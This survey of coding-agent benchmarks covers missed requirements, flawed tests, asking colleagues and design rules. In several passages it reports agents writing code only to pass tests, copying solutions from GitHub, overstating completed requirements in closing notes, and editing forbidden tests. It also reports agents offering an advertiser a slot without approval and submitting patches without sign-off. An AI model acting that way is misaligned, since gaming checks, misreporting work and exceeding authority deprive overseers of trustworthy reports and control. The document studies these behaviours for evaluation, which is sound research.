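Zhou and colleagues ran three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode) with six models each, twice on every task. The agents saw only the repository and the original request. On average they resolved 31.5% of the tasks. The best combination, OpenCode with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%, and the worst, Codex with MiniMax M3, resolved 17.8%.

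In 46.7% of all runs, the agent failed mainly because it had misunderstood the requirements or planned the change badly. That is about two thirds of the failures. The shares differed widely between the 18 combinations of harness and model:

| Stage at which the run first went wrong | Share of all runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

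For most combinations, requirements were the largest group. Zhou and colleagues also had a model check how much of the reference material turned up in the record of each run. Agents covered the general intent of a request best. They did worse on details closer to the code: Claude Code covered 54.2% of the points on code structure and naming, and Codex covered 42.0% of those and 41.9% of the points on data structures. For the plans, coverage fell steadily from where to edit, to how to edit, to which constraints the edit must respect and how to validate it:

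| Harness | Where to edit | How to edit | Constraints and validation | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

The fall is similar for all three harnesses. It fits the Kubernetes experiment, in which agents found the right file and then fixed only part of the problem. Coverage should be interpreted cautiously, though, because OpenCode had by far the lowest coverage and the highest average resolve rate (last column). An agent can respect a constraint without mentioning it, so coverage partly measures how much an agent writes down.

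A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned each failed run to a stage by reading a shortened record of it alongside the reference answers and naming the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong. On a sample of 50 failed runs, its label matched the one people had agreed on in 46. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 81% and 97%. Even 81% agreement is enough to support the finding that agents fail on requirements more often than on planning. The labels are less useful for judging whether a missed requirement was the only thing wrong with a run, because a run that missed a requirement and also contained a coding mistake counts only as a requirements failure.

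DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved about the same share of tasks in Codex (40.5%) and Claude Code (39.3%), but its failures were labeled very differently. In Codex, 26.4% of runs failed on requirements and 23.9% on code, compared with 40.5% and 7.4% in Claude Code. Either the harness changes how the model fails, or the judge interprets the records from the two harnesses differently.

SWE-RPG did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as those in Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series. Its 31.5% therefore describes agents below the frontier, and each of them worked alone, with nobody to ask. (Whether agents ask for missing information when they can is a separate matter.)

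### Missed requirements behind a passing score

SWE-RPG looks for missed requirements only in failed runs, but an agent can also pass despite missing one. Yao and colleagues looked for such cases among 4,487 runs that five benchmarks had marked as successful. For each run, an agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the patch might violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent, judging by the task description alone, threw out tests for behaviour that the task didn't call for.

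At least one valid new test failed in 1,545 of the runs (34.4%). Counting these runs as failures lowers the overall resolve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The 34.4% includes failures on both stated and unstated requirements, and some of the agents had deliberately written code that only satisfied the tests.

One case was an honest oversight. The task was to let users of a small programming language assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. A user could then write `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list `a`. The agent's patch copied the elements one at a time into the same list it was reading from. With the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it produces 1, 2, 2, 1 instead of 4, 3, 2, 1, because it overwrites the 3 and 4 before copying them. The patch passed the official tests because they only assigned one list to a different one.

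The description never mentions assigning a list to itself, but its requirements imply that case, and an engineer who had worked on such a language would probably think of it. Maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test, often for reasons beyond how the code behaves.

### When the task is at fault

The opposite error is a test that rejects a correct patch because it checks for something the agent could not have known. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large attempt to find tasks with this problem. In it, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers for each task. A task counted as flawed if any of the three saw a serious problem. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench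 Verified from those that remained.

One of the flawed tasks concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test checks for a warning with exact wording, including the versions in which the change would happen. They chose this wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see.

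Three reviewers per task still let many flaws through. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced one particular implementation. In a task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails before a single test has run.
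- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the request. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues in one function. The task description contains only one of them, while the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only 138 tasks that a strong model found difficult and left the other 362 unexamined, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had memorised some of the solutions, and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro instead.

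### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent these problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. People rewrote each issue into a fuller description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. If a task called for new functions or classes, they also gave the names the tests expected. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

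That rise seems to overstate how much the models improved. The starting figure matches a run of GPT-5 in which each attempt stopped after 50 steps or two dollars of computing. In its main results, where it does not mention the two-dollar limit, the same paper reports 41.8% for GPT-5 on a higher reasoning setting and 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI also audited this benchmark and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, Codex-based agents examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents had the full repository and could run its tests. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion from the description,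 the tests and the gold patch before they saw the filter's findings. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI used these two counts to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

The auditors sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the description leaves open.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
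- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three problems usually lower them. This partly explains how models could reach 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Some models had also found the answers online. According to Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked access to the site.

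Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the audit may have missed some flaws. The engineers and agents also did not always agree on what was wrong with a task; their categories overlapped in 74% of cases.

### Inferable or underspecified?

A vague description doesn't necessarily make a task unfair, so the Codex agents in the audit needed the whole repository. OpenAI distinguishes ordinary ambiguity, which an agent can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from true underspecification, which an agent can't resolve that way. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) similarly counts a task as underspecified if its description lacks necessary information that only the patches could supply.

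By this standard, the OpenRefine task is fair because the code and tests show how to handle CSV, even though the request leaves it out. The scikit-learn and pylint tasks are unfair because reading could not reveal the wording of a warning or the name of a function that did not exist yet.

Sometimes the evidence in the repository even suggests a different answer from the expected one. In one Django task, a date form crashed on extremely large years. The only requirement in the issue was that the form should not crash, but the hidden test requires it to return the exact text "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, Django already returned whatever the user had typed, so a sensible fix that followed this pattern would have failed the test.

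The example comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which looked for such tests in two whole benchmarks. It asked two models from different companies whether the tests would pass every correct solution written by competent developers who knew the repository and had read the description, but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. A task counted as flawed only if both models answered no. By this standard, 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%) were flawed. On tasks that earlier audits had sorted into good and bad, the method flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones.

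Aggarwal and Hu then checked the result by running code. They had a model loosen only the disputed parts of the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading agents. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches pass, they also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct, but some may have passed because the loosening removed a fair requirement that they failed to meet.

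The two models had the description and the tests but not the repository, so they may have flagged some requirements that an agent could infer from conventions in the code. The same 30 leading agents resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. When an agent resolved a flagged task, it must have inferred the missing detail from the code, guessed it or remembered it from training, but the scores don't show which.

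### What happens when the task states everything

Deng and colleagues measured how much their added requirements helped. With the full description, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. With only the rewritten issue, the rates fell to 8.4% and 8.2%, so removing the written requirements and names eliminated about two thirds of the successes. They attribute the drop mainly to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and reject valid ones that use other names. The experiment doesn't show how many of the lost tasks a good engineer would have solved by reading the code.

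Much of what an agent needs to pass the tests is the names of new functions and classes, which take little text to supply. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares ways of telling an agent about them. One method reveals only the names that the hidden tests and the solution share, an average of 1.2 per task on SWE-Bench Pro. Another reveals the names that SWE-Bench Pro's own approach would include, 17.2 per task. On 131 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 69.5% with the short list and between 70.2% and 72.5% with three longer ones. Longer hints can also give the solution away. For a task about language settings in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the short hint contains the function's name, location and parameters. The full hint is 13 times as long and includes the command to run, the languages to prefer and the error to raise.

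Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. In 141 of the 480, the main defect was a test that required something unstated. One task on vuls, a security scanner, told the agent to use the name of an application's folder if it found no other name. Two agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the developers' code removes the ".app" ending. The repaired description includes this requirement.

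If a hidden test checked a requirement that the task left out, the team added the requirement without explaining how to implement it. They dropped the task if stating the requirement would have given away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution, then tried to solve the new version from its text. The team kept the new version only if that engineer's code passed the tests.

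Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Three of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested also have scores on this version: Kimi K3 resolves 97.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 93.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra 92.4%. On SWE-RPG, Kimi K3 averaged 46.6%, and the other two were between 22.3% and 29.2%. The comparison is rough because the tasks, harnesses and settings differ, and models may have seen more of the older benchmark in training. But the gaps are at least 50 points, so inability to write the code is unlikely to be the main reason these models fail on SWE-RPG. The repaired benchmark tests whether an agent can build what a description specifies, but provides little evidence of whether the agent would have noticed what the description left out.

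### How many of SWE-RPG's requirements could anyone infer?

SWE-RPG uses the original requests with nothing added, which makes its tasks more realistic than SWE-Bench Pro's but also more likely to be underspecified. Its reference answers come partly from the merged pull request, so an answer may record a decision that the developers made along the way and that could not be inferred from the old repository. Zhou and colleagues required evidence for each answer, but that evidence included the developers' own patch. They also checked that the tests target the intended behaviour. This should exclude tests that are too wide, like SymPy's, but a test can target the right behaviour and still require a specific function name. Unlike Dan and colleagues, they did not have an engineer solve the tasks without seeing the solution.

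It is least clear whether agents could work out the points on code structure, naming and data structures. An existing convention may determine such a point, or the developers may have picked one of several good options. Agents also covered these points worst, which may be partly due to the tasks themselves.

The benchmark's results allow a rough estimate of how many tasks contain a requirement that nobody could infer. Every agent should miss such a requirement, whatever its model or harness. The combination of model and harness with the fewest requirement failures had them in 24.5% of its runs, so at most about a quarter of the tasks should contain one. The combination with the most had them in 46.0%, so at least 21 of those percentage points must come from tasks on which another agent met the requirements. The estimate relies on the judge's labels, and the share of unfair tasks would be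 higher if agents passed some of them through lucky guesses or remembered solutions. The estimate is close to the rates in other benchmarks, where auditors found serious flaws in between a sixth and a third of the tasks.

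## Can agents get missing information from people and records?

An agent that can't work out a requirement from the repository can ask somebody or look through old messages. The agents in SWE-RPG could do neither. In several newer benchmarks, language models play the clients and colleagues who know the missing facts. Agents that question them do far better than agents that guess, but they still miss many of those facts and often fail to implement the ones they learn.

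### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up a colleague's time and may hold up the work, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *R* > *Q*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *R* is the cost of putting a wrong guess right, and *Q* is the cost of the question.

In the payments example, the agent has to decide whether it can safely resend an order that the bank did not answer. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that resending is a mistake. If it guesses wrong, a programmer would need three hours to replace the finished job with one that waits for a check of the bank statement, while a colleague could answer the question in ten minutes. The expected time lost by guessing is 0.2 × 180 = 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. Asking saves time whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10 ÷ 180, or about 6%, so the agent should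 ask even if it is fairly confident. If it is just as unsure about which folder the new job belongs in, and moving a file takes five minutes, guessing loses one minute on average. It should then pick a folder and mention the choice in the pull request.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer notices the mistake. If nobody does, *R* includes the money that sellers receive twice. On the Monday when 90,000 euros of payments fail, a one-in-a-thousand chance that resending them pays the full amount twice has an expected cost of 90 euros, which is more than ten minutes of most people's time costs. The agent also has to notice that it is guessing. In the experiment that removed values from a repository, Codex with GPT-5 never did.

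Agents rarely ask users for missing information in everyday use. In the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users corrected or redirected the agent in nearly half of turns, while agents asked for clarification in roughly 3%. Some of those corrections had nothing to do with missing information, since a user may have found a bug or had a new idea. But the difference is so wide that users were probably supplying many details the agent could have asked for.

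Late answers also waste work. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026), an AI-written summary of a study of 3,553 agent sessions, reports that requirements arriving after coding had begun led to about twice as much deleted code as other edits. Warning the agent that a change was coming made no measurable difference. The finished code was about as correct either way, so the harm to users was the extra time and tokens.

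### Questioning a client before the work starts

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much asking questions helps agents. Its 100 tasks are software jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website, rebuilt to run on a local machine. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a model that plays the client and knows the full requirements. Another model checks every reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent can ask any number of questions before it starts to build, but gets no answers after that. It passes a task only if its software passes every acceptance test.

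GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Two weaker models also attempted the tasks with no questions allowed, and again with the complete requirements in hand from the start:

| Model | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

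Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between scores with almost no information and scores with complete information for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Scores without questions are so low partly because the hidden details include how to start the program and the format of its input and output. A program that gets these wrong may fail before the tests reach the parts that work. Even with complete requirements, more than a quarter of the tasks failed on average. Missing information can't explain those failures unless the tests demand something the requirements leave out.

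The researchers also checked what the agents had understood. After the conversation with the client, a separate copy of each agent answered 512 questions about the requirements, about five per task. Depending on the model, the agent's code passed the tests for a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent had explained that requirement correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when its explanation was wrong. Agents misunderstood 2.8% to 6.4% of even the requirements that the client had told them in full.

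The setting is easier than work inside a company in two ways. The agents had instructions to ask about important details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The client also knows everything from the start. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up within the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came up later, when an agent that asks all its questions at the beginning would already be building.

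In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a simulated user who reveals requirements bit by bit and criticises the work. Strong models usually found out most of what the user wanted, and few of the remaining failures happened only because the agent hadn't asked a question. The agents introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and had trouble keeping the code correct as feedback accumulated.

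The final code doesn't show how much a user had to correct the agent. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded sessions with real users into tasks that a simulated user can replay. The simulated user steps in only when the agent's work meets conditions taken from the recording. For example, it might step in when the agent has left out something that the original user had to ask for. A judge model inspects the finished repository, and a separate measure records how much correcting the user did. An agent that needed five corrections and one that needed none could have the same resolve rate if their final code were equally good.

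### Asking around a company

The facts that a change depends on are often spread across several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and each know only some of the facts. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, in 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a brief handoff, must learn from colleagues and records what to build, and must resolve any contradictions between these sources. Hidden tests then check its code.

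*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for German software teams, has the fullest description of the results. The handoff averages just over 200 words. The agent has eight hours and can read a project board, documents in several versions, chat logs and old merge requests (pull requests). On average, six colleagues hold the requirements of an assignment. The work ends with a note telling the team what the agent has done. The assignments are far larger than those in most benchmarks. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, while the average gold patch in SWE-RPG changes 57 lines.

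Eleven models took part, and only two of them got far:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving (best of the others) | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages at all on average, and learned about 2% of the requirements that they held.

In the runs studied, Claude Opus 5.5 was good at choosing whom to ask. On average, 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for that item. But it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it didn't follow up. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question. In the payments example, the agent might ask the head of finance whether there is a limit on daily payouts. The head of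 finance is in a meeting and promises to reply by noon, but the agent submits a job with no limit at eleven.

The agent also failed tests for requirements it already knew. These made up 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done in its closing notes, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests, so a reviewer could not rely on the notes to find unmet requirements. Agents also altered or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests.

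The detailed figures on questions and reports cover only one model. GPT-6 Astra sorted the agents' behaviour into categories, and the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory. The counts of failed tests are more reliable because they come from running the code.

### Recovering requirements from old messages

An agent may also join a project halfway through, when most of the requirements are in past conversations. In *Take It from Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a real project's message history, a new request, and the project's files as they stood at the time of the request. Their benchmark, ReqMemBench, draws on 44 projects that produced software, documents or circuit boards, with complete histories of 18 to 1,075 messages. For 37 requests from seven of the projects, the researchers could also run tests on the delivered work. On average, 187 messages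 came before each of these requests.

Three checks decide the result. The build check shows whether the project still builds or its files are still valid, the target test whether the agent made the requested change, and the regression check whether earlier requirements still hold. The score is

complete-delivery rate = number of requests on which all three checks pass ÷ number of all requests

Four OpenAI models in Codex and two Anthropic models in Claude Code each tried every request once, with 30 minutes per attempt. They succeeded in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). GPT-6 Astra completed 4 of its 37 requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed none.

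The long history was an obvious possible cause of the failures, so the researchers repeated the test with only the messages about the requirements in question, about nine on average. The success rate fell to 2.70%, with six successes instead of 11. The drop could be chance, but nothing suggests that a shorter history helped.

The researchers also had the models write down what they had understood for a larger set of 349 requests. With the full history, GPT-6 Sol identified 68% of the relevant requirements but scored only 0.27 out of 1 for getting their specific settings right. The models then had to state what the requirements would be after the new request took effect. None of the six got this completely right on any of the 312 requests that contained enough information to go ahead. One wrong field was enough to make an answer count as wrong. But even with partial credit, the best model,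 Claude Opus 5.5, averaged only 0.17 out of 1.

In one case, a client asked to move the battery connector on a circuit board to the back. Before processing the request, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly listed the board's eight mounting holes and their size. In its updated list, the model moved the connector but left out the mounting holes, although the client had said nothing about removing them.

A model can also ask questions when it doesn't need to. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly decided to go ahead on 256 of the 312 requests, while GPT-6 Sol did so on only 148. In this part of the test, the models couldn't open the project's files, where they might have found some of the answers.

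### What if the agent knows everything?

Both research teams also ran an experiment in which agents didn't have to search for information. In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving received the complete requirements at the start. Their pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests each rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model completed any additional assignments.

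In the takeover study, agents received either a correct statement of the requirements as they stood before the request, or a correct statement of what should hold after it. The table gives the averages over the six combinations of model and harness:

| What the agent received | Build check | Target test | Regression check | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.6% | 6.3% | 51.4% | 4.95% |
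| Relevant messages only | 47.3% | 3.2% | 40.5% | 2.70% |
| Correct requirements before the request | 60.4% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 4.50% |
| Correct requirements after the request | 96.4% | 9.0% | 91.0% | 8.11% |

Even when the agents knew exactly what the result should be, they delivered only 18 of 222 attempts.

Two measurements on SWE-CoWork, using different methods and models, suggest that missing information accounts for a little under half of agents' failures and implementation for slightly more. GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of the tests when it had to find the requirements itself and 21% when it was given all of them, so having the information removed about 43% of its failures. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar split, as it already had the requirement in 56% of its traceable failures.

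In the takeover study, the build and regression checks are weak evidence of how well agents implement a change, because every starting project already passed both and failed only the target test. An agent that changed nothing would score 100% on both checks and 0% on the target test, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it had the correct target. The rise from 58.6% to 96.4% on the build check may mean that agents understood what to preserve, as Wang, Fu and colleagues believe, or only that they attempted less and broke less. The researchers suspect that agents hold on to earlier assumptions or edit one spot and leave the rest of the project inconsistent with it.

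The target test may also require information that the supplied text lacks. The coding agents received a short summary of each requirement and its final settings, so a sound solution would fail a test that depends on a file name or output format missing from that summary. Auditors have found flaws of this kind in a sixth to a third of the tasks in the benchmarks they examined. Such flaws would produce the same pattern of high build and regression rates and a low target rate. Having an engineer attempt the 37 requests from the supplied statements alone could show how many are solvable.

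Li, Wang and colleagues guarded against this in SWE-Clar. For every task, they built another correct version of the software and a faulty version that violated a requirement. All 100 correct versions passed, and every faulty version failed the tests for the requirement it violated. Supplying the requirements raised the share of tasks fully completed from 6% to 75%. This is strong evidence that supplying missing information can turn failure into success, at least on tasks with about five requirements.

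### How strict scoring multiplies small errors

The number of requirements explains much of the contrast between SWE-Clar and SWE-CoWork. If an agent meets each of *n* requirements with probability *q*, and the outcomes are independent, then

chance of meeting all of them = *q*ⁿ

An agent that is right 95% of the time completes 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of assignments with fifty requirements:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 20 requirements | 50 requirements |
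|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 10% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 79% | 31% | 0.9% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 75% in SWE-Clar corresponds to about 94% per requirement. An assignment with fifty requirements is like ten such jobs in a row, so the same model would complete 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of them. The top two rows are close to GPT-6 Astra's test results in SWE-CoWork without and with the requirements. With twenty requirements, the improvement from 63% to 79% raises the chance of full success from one in ten thousand to just under one in a hundred, which would still average less than one full success across 101 assignments.

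SWE-CoWork's figures show that real requirements are not independent. If they were, an agent that passes 63% of the tests would almost never finish a sizable assignment, yet GPT-6 Astra finished eight. Its successes must be concentrated in the easier assignments. Information can therefore improve the hard assignments a good deal without finishing any of them. The version that passes 79% of the tests would be much more useful to a programmer who plans to complete the work by hand, but no more useful to a manager who wants to merge it unchanged.

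This arithmetic doesn't explain the takeover results. Complete delivery there requires only three checks, and when agents had the correct target, almost all their failures involved the target test.

### Better results in the office than in the code

Late-2026 models do much better when the work is easy and the difficulty comes from the people around it. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one simulated workday in a job such as customer service or logistics, with mail, chat and a calendar. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations, and a language model plays the 482 coworkers. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort passed 68.2% of the tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% in all three.

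The agents' failures mostly involved authority and tact. Averaged over the models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the checks that depended on other people. Within that second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion and fairness. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. In two of three runs, Astra 6.2 offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. Some of this is difficult for people as well. When 54 professionals worked through the same days, the average agent did better than they did on everything except discretion.

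The best model also did well in *ORGWorld* (Wong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 56 nine-hour workdays with a company handbook, nine business systems and 15 colleagues. To pass a day, the agent has to fulfil every responsibility and take no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed less than 20%.

These scores are roughly ten times the completion rates in SWE-CoWork, for at least two reasons besides the easier work. CoworkerBench has fewer than six checks per task, so small errors have less chance to add up. The leading models on CoworkerBench and ORGWorld are also newer than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which led SWE-CoWork.

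*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns 246 issues from SWE-bench into 250 scenarios in which four or five agents act for different people in a software team. One agent writes the patch, another reviews it, a third approves the files it may touch, and a fourth runs the tests and submits it. Each agent has notes that the others can't read. The teams were better at following the process than at fixing the bug. Teams of Claude Opus 4.7 completed the required workflow in 84.8% of the scenarios. Among the frontier-model teams whose patches the researchers ran through SWE-bench's official tests, the best resolved only 35.2%. Depending on the model, between 63% and 81% of the runs that completed the workflow produced a patch that failed those tests.

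The setup may partly explain the low resolve rate. Agents worked on a reduced copy of each repository, with a median of four files and 116 lines, while the official tests ran on the full project. A patch could therefore conflict with code that nobody on the team could open.

In some scenarios, the person who had to sign off on a change could not read the records needed to judge it. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept waiting for the sign-off until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually submitted the patch without the sign-off. An engineer would normally have told a manager that the records were unavailable.

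### What simulated colleagues leave out

Language models play the people in nearly all these studies, and they behave differently from real people in ways that could raise or lower the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra plays all 26 colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen notes that the study doesn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. A real colleague might see what the agent is building and warn it without being asked, which would raise the agent's success rate. Another might misremember, be on holiday, or lose patience with repeated questions. In SWE-Clar, a second model corrects the client's replies before they reach the agent, which rarely happens with real clients.

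Changing only the simulator can also change scores, so Barres and colleagues put tight limits on theirs. A simulated coworker in CoworkerBench acts only when the agent's actions or the script give it a turn, and software discards any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as written. In three of four stages, people who hadn't helped write the tasks checked whether the tasks were realistic and fair. These controls make comparisons between models more reliable, but they can't make the simulating model behave like a particular person.

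Simulated colleagues make tacit knowledge look easier to obtain than it is, because somebody had to write every fact they know into their instructions. A simulated head of finance would know the limit of 200,000 euros a day and state it when the agent asked about limits. The real head of finance has never thought of that limit as a rule for software, and might remember it only when the account ran empty.

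## Do patches that pass the tests fit the project's design?

Even when an agent has found the relevant code, learned every requirement and written a patch that passes all the tests, a maintainer may refuse to merge it, because other people will have to understand the change and build on it for years. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review test-passing patches from agents. It estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of them, even after adjusting for how often they reject human-written ones. The study used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models do better on related measures, but a gap remains.

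### What tests leave unchecked

Tests compare a piece of code's result with an expected one, so they can't detect a flaw that doesn't yet change the result. In the payments example, suppose the repository already has a function that finds the next day the bank is open. An agent that hasn't noticed it writes its own version for the morning retry job. Both functions give the same dates and every test passes. A year later the government adds a public holiday, a programmer updates only the original function, and the retry job sends its orders on the holiday, when the bank is closed.

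Besides reuse of existing code, maintainers care about architecture, meaning how a program's parts divide the work, and about conventions, such as which errors a function should handle itself. They try to keep compatibility promises so that older programs and unusual setups keep working. They also want code that the next programmer can easily read and change.

A patch can do exactly what the user wants and still make the next change harder. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes an example from jsonschema, a tool written in C++. The task was to send every warning through one new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel command-line programs use for messages about problems. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function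 and printed the remaining lines to standard error directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the rest will still go to standard error. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch.

Other flaws change the result, but only in a setting that the tests don't cover. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a Django bug that produced duplicate results from a database. A developer tried to fix it with `distinct()`, which removes repeated rows. The patch passed every test and the project merged it, then reverted it when developers noticed that it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the database systems that Django supports. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three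 solutions and settled on `Exists()`, which only checks whether a matching row exists. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro also chose `distinct()`, which counted as resolving the issue under SWE-bench's rule. Since the developer's original attempt, the project's reviewers have written down why `distinct()` is a mistake here.

### How often agents break a project's rules

Yu and colleagues used such review discussions to build a benchmark, SWE-Shield. Language models read the review threads in six projects, picked out suggestions about design, and combined related suggestions into rules that state a problem, the acceptable solutions and when each one applies. Human annotators then checked which rules were relevant to which issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and kept 1,787 matches between rules and issues, covering 495 issues. Three models grade each patch by voting on whether it satisfies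 each rule, violates it, or does something the rule doesn't cover.

The table shows the results for three agents on the issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Met every rule that applied | Broke at least one rule | No rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
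| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |

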